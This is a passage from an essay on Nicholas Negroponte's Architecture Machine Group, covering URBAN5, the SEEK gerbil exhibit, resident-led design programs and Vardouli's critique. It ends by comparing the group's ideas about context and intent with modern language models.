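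Negroponte's best-known example was about his son. At a year and a half, the boy understood "Do you want to brush your teeth?" at half past eight in the morning, when Negroponte was standing in a towel after a shower. If Negroponte came home at half past eight in the evening and asked the same question at the front door, the boy would have no idea what he was talking about. In the morning, he had gotten most of the meaning from the situation and his experience of earlier mornings.

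The boy may have been responding to the towel and hardly understood the words. An older child would understand the question at the front door too, but find it odd. The example therefore shows that context matters most to a listener with little language. It still applies to URBAN5, which had a small vocabulary and no contextual cue like the towel.

Negroponte thought the language theories of his time would be no more productive than the automatic translation projects of the 1950s and early 1960s, because researchers kept looking for meaning in the language itself and studied conversation as outsiders, usually through a single channel. A transcript of the scene at the front door, for example, would contain a sensible question but nothing to indicate the boy's confusion.

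### Conversation at a distance

Johnson had also drawn up a scale of dialogue, which Negroponte reproduced. It ranks conversations by how far away their subject is in time or space. Lovemaking is at the near end, because the participants themselves are the subject. Shared tools and hands-on instruction come close to that end, blackboards and light pens are further out, and programming and the telegraph are at the far end.

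People at the far end can't point at what they mean, so they have to agree on definitions beforehand. Negroponte wrote that computer scientists preferred to work there because they could fix every definition in advance. Towards the near end, people rely more and more on gestures, facial expressions and tone of voice, until words become almost useless.

URBAN5 occupied two places on this scale. The designer drew with a light pen but typed criteria, which is closer to sending a telegram. When the program failed to recognise "studios", the designer had to find another phrase, even if a studio was visible on the screen. If the designer could have touched that studio with the pen and typed "this needs outdoor access", the program would not have needed to recognise the word.

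The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who wrote the introduction to the book's first chapter, also defined intelligence in terms of conversation. By his definition, an outside observer ascribes intelligence to a conversation if and only if the dialogue shows understanding. Pask treated a topic as a relation, such as the one between a studio and the open air. To understand it, a participant needs a concept, which is a procedure for bringing the relation about, and a memory, which is a procedure for reproducing that concept. By this standard, a program that could detect a missing balcony but not work out how to provide one would not understand outdoor access.

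Pask's definition is hard to reconcile with Negroponte's complaint about studying conversation from outside, because it gives an outside observer the final judgement. The two are compatible if the observer judges only whether the participants understood each other and lets them decide what their remarks mean. But an observer who lacks their shared history may also misjudge whether they understood each other, because remarks that make sense to old friends can sound like nonsense to anyone else.

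Negroponte thought close colleagues leave a great deal unsaid because each expects the other to infer it. With Pask's help, he proposed that a machine should have three models to make such inferences:

- its model of the user, including habits of drawing and attitudes to architecture
- its model of the user's model of the machine
- its model of what the user thinks the machine's model of the user is

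Guy Weinzapfel, who managed projects in the laboratory, gave Vardouli an example from driving. A driver at a roundabout slows down if you don't seem to have noticed the car and speeds up if you do. The driver acts on a model of your model of the road. Similarly, a designer may leave out the doors because the program has always added them before. A program with only the first model might add the doors correctly, but it could not infer that the designer had been relying on it to do so.

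When the machine couldn't infer what a user meant, Negroponte saw nothing wrong with its asking "Do you mean ...?" The first model would also be easy to test, because the machine could check its guess, a moment or a year later, against what the user turned out to want.

### SEEK and the gerbils

A machine that receives only typed sentences can't perceive physical objects, such as a towel. Negroponte called computers the most sensory-deprived of "intellectual engines" and wanted them to collect information for themselves, because a designer's verbal description might be biased or incomplete. His laboratory built an eye from sixteen photocells, as well as GROPE, a toy tank with crude vision. He concluded that a machine would need a body like his own to share in intelligent behaviour.

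Negroponte's own account of context, however, implied that senses could supply only part of what was missing. A camera can record the towel, but the meaning, he had argued, lies in what the boy has learned to expect from it. He admitted that the group had been driven by "blind faith" that the new sensors and limbs would somehow fall into place.

SEEK, the group's 1970 museum exhibit, applied this idea. Its computer stored a model of where some 500 blocks should be in a strictly rectilinear arrangement. Gerbils kept knocking the blocks out of place, so the real blocks no longer matched the model. SEEK straightened any block it found slightly askew. If a block had moved a long way, SEEK straightened it in its new position, "on the assumption that the gerbils wanted it there".

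The machine could measure how far a block had moved, and its programmers supplied the rule for inferring intent from that distance. A gerbil running from a noise might knock a block across the cage without meaning to move it. Another might nudge a block by a centimetre to widen the entrance to a nest, and the arm would move it back. The rule would be wrong in both cases. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the distance a block moves is poor evidence of whether the gerbil meant to move it.

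Negroponte also describes no way for SEEK to detect a wrong guess. If a gerbil moved the same block again, the move could have been a protest or another accident. Weinzapfel, who joined the group after the exhibition, told Vardouli that the gerbils had no idea what they were doing and were "just shoving stuff around". If so, their moves expressed no wishes for SEEK to infer.

Negroponte reported a constantly changing architecture that reflected how the animals used the place. This is weak evidence of success, because if somebody had shaken the cage every hour, the layout would also have kept changing and reflected the shaking. A better test would have been whether the gerbils disturbed the rearranged blocks less than blocks the arm placed at random.

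In 2019, an interviewer quoted Steenson's statement that SEEK "tended to kill the gerbils", and Negroponte did not address it in his reply. It is unclear from the quotation how the animals died or how many there were. In 1970, a reviewer for Studio International called the questions raised by SEEK "urgently significant", although the exhibition's main computer was out of order. The reviewer was unconvinced by a description of SEEK as the first piece of computer art.

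By 1974 the laboratory's equipment had surpassed what Negroponte had imagined in his 1970 book. He admitted that the group too often worked on better operating systems, graphics and hardware while "begging the major issues" of how people make architecture and what makes up intelligence. SEEK supports his criticism, because although its arm and sensing were real achievements, a more accurate arm would not have improved the guess it was carrying out.

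### From the architect to the resident

If the meaning of a home depends on the experience of the person living there, an architect is badly placed to supply it. Once Negroponte had decided that artificial intelligence was distant, he planned instead to let residents design for themselves. He limited the idea mainly to homes and excluded hospitals and airports. He also argued that an architect bears little risk, because other people live with the mistakes.

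Negroponte proposed a "design amplifier", a machine that would provide technical expertise, such as calculating heat and structure, while the resident made the decisions. URBAN5 was the closest existing example he could name, but he also called it "the ultimate paternalist", partly because it served the architect instead of the resident.

Replacing the architect with a program could move the paternalism into the program. Negroponte's example was ARCHIT, which Huck Rorick described in 1971. It asked who did most of the cooking, and the user answered "Carol". It then suggested putting the everyday dining area in the kitchen so that Carol would not be isolated, and the user agreed. After establishing that formal dinners took place twelve times a year, it asked whether a separate dining area was necessary, and the user said no. Negroponte thought readers should be appalled that the program had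 browbeaten the user out of a dining room without finding out whether Carol liked having the kitchen to herself.

Negroponte wanted to avoid opening a conversation with questions, because questions influence the answers. He had noticed that rooms on Aegean islands rarely had names, and that one person might eat where another slept. A program that begins by asking about the dining area assumes that the house has a separate place for eating. His approval of "Do you mean ...?" is consistent with this concern, because that question responds to something the user has already done.

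His alternative was a program called SQUINT. The resident drew a plan of their present home with a ballpoint pen on ordinary paper. The program located the spaces and the openings between them, then reduced the plan to a graph of rooms and connections, without measurements. Other programs used the graph to generate different plans with similar connections, to prompt comments from the resident. SQUINT could badly misinterpret a drawing. In one case, it misread a single step in the floor and inferred that all movement through the house passed through the guest closet.

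The French architect Yona Friedman, whose ideas had encouraged Negroponte's turn to residents, objected to machines learning about their users. He thought a machine that studied residents would end up deciding for them while they bore the risk of its errors. He wanted the machine only to warn residents about the likely consequences of their choices, so that the residents did the learning. Negroponte thought the machine needed a learning period in which to try to understand what the resident meant.

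According to Vardouli, the group built a program called Architecture-by-Yourself around Friedman's method between 1973 and 1975. In 2019 Negroponte recalled that the group had been interested in participatory architecture for a couple of years, and in making computers easier to use for much longer.

### Whose assumptions the tool carries

Vardouli argues that a tool for giving people control over design is itself designed, so it contains its makers' assumptions about what designing is. She applies this criticism to Friedman's method as well as Negroponte's. In Negroponte's case, she points to the graph, for which somebody had decided beforehand that a home consists of separate spaces joined by links. Negroponte presented the graph as something the machine extracted from the resident's sketch, which made it seem to belong to the resident. The group's 1971 funding application also proposed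 to build knowledge of architecture into the machine, so that it would only have to learn about the user.

A resident might draw a kitchen with a bench under the street window, where she talks to passing neighbours. A new plan based on a graph of rooms and doors would keep the kitchen next to the hall, but could turn the window towards the back yard. Negroponte did allow for labels such as orientation and for links based on sight or sound, so a programmer could have provided for the view, but only after realising that it might matter.

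Negroponte defended the machine by arguing that it would come to understand the resident instead of translating for the resident. He compared it to a good teacher, who helps students discover things for themselves. The generated plans were supposed to start a conversation, so the resident could object to the lost window. He also saw the danger that a machine intelligent enough for this conversation might impose its own meanings, as an architect does, and he left that as an open question.

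Vardouli's argument is stronger. Negroponte himself had criticised Forrester's model because its makers' omissions biased the results, noting that its city had no suburbs. The same criticism applies to a graph with no street window. Negroponte's defence works where residents can see what the program has left out and can add it back. That is easier when a window is missing than when the program assumes that a home consists of rooms.

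### Unclear requests and language models

Some of Negroponte's conclusions about language now look wrong. Language models learn largely from text, where he thought researchers should stop looking for meaning. They translate well and can explain why a parent in a towel might mention teeth, even though they don't have a body like his.

URBAN5's trouble with "studios" is gone, because a language model can usually work out an unfamiliar term from the rest of the sentence. It can also use the earlier conversation to interpret "same as last time", and designers no longer have to state every criterion. In *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, Rost (2026) treats interpreting intent in rich contexts as an ability that has matured rapidly, and describes how software might use it. In one scenario, somebody types "To Stephanie" in a blank workspace and the system sets up an email. When the message mentions the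 shop, the system offers to insert a shopping list the two people shared the day before.

Another scenario is closer to URBAN5. A person sketches a garden on a tablet and draws a rough oval for a pond. The system adds ripples, displays a note that the depth may require filtration and offers to add a filter, although nobody has typed a criterion about water quality. The person can ignore the note and keep drawing, so it is less intrusive than URBAN5's question to Ted.

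However, the system asks about the filter without first checking that the oval is a pond. An oval in a garden plan could also be a sandpit or a flowerbed, and the ripples mark it as a pond before anyone has confirmed that. SEEK's programmers similarly assumed that a block's position showed what a gerbil wanted. A language model has far more evidence, but it still has to choose when to ask and what to ask about. Rost's paper is conceptual and doesn't test these scenarios, so it can't show how often a model would guess correctly or ask at the right moment.

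The winter garden problem also remains. If a designer encloses the sixth studio without comment, the drawing and the conversation may not show whether it was a mistake or a change of mind. A language model could ask, though one trained on people's approval might be too ready to accept the change. Rost also asks whose norms such systems contain, which is close to Vardouli's criticism of the graph. A resident could at least look for the missing window in a graph, but a language model's assumptions are spread across billions of numerical weights, where neither the resident nor the programmer can simply read them.
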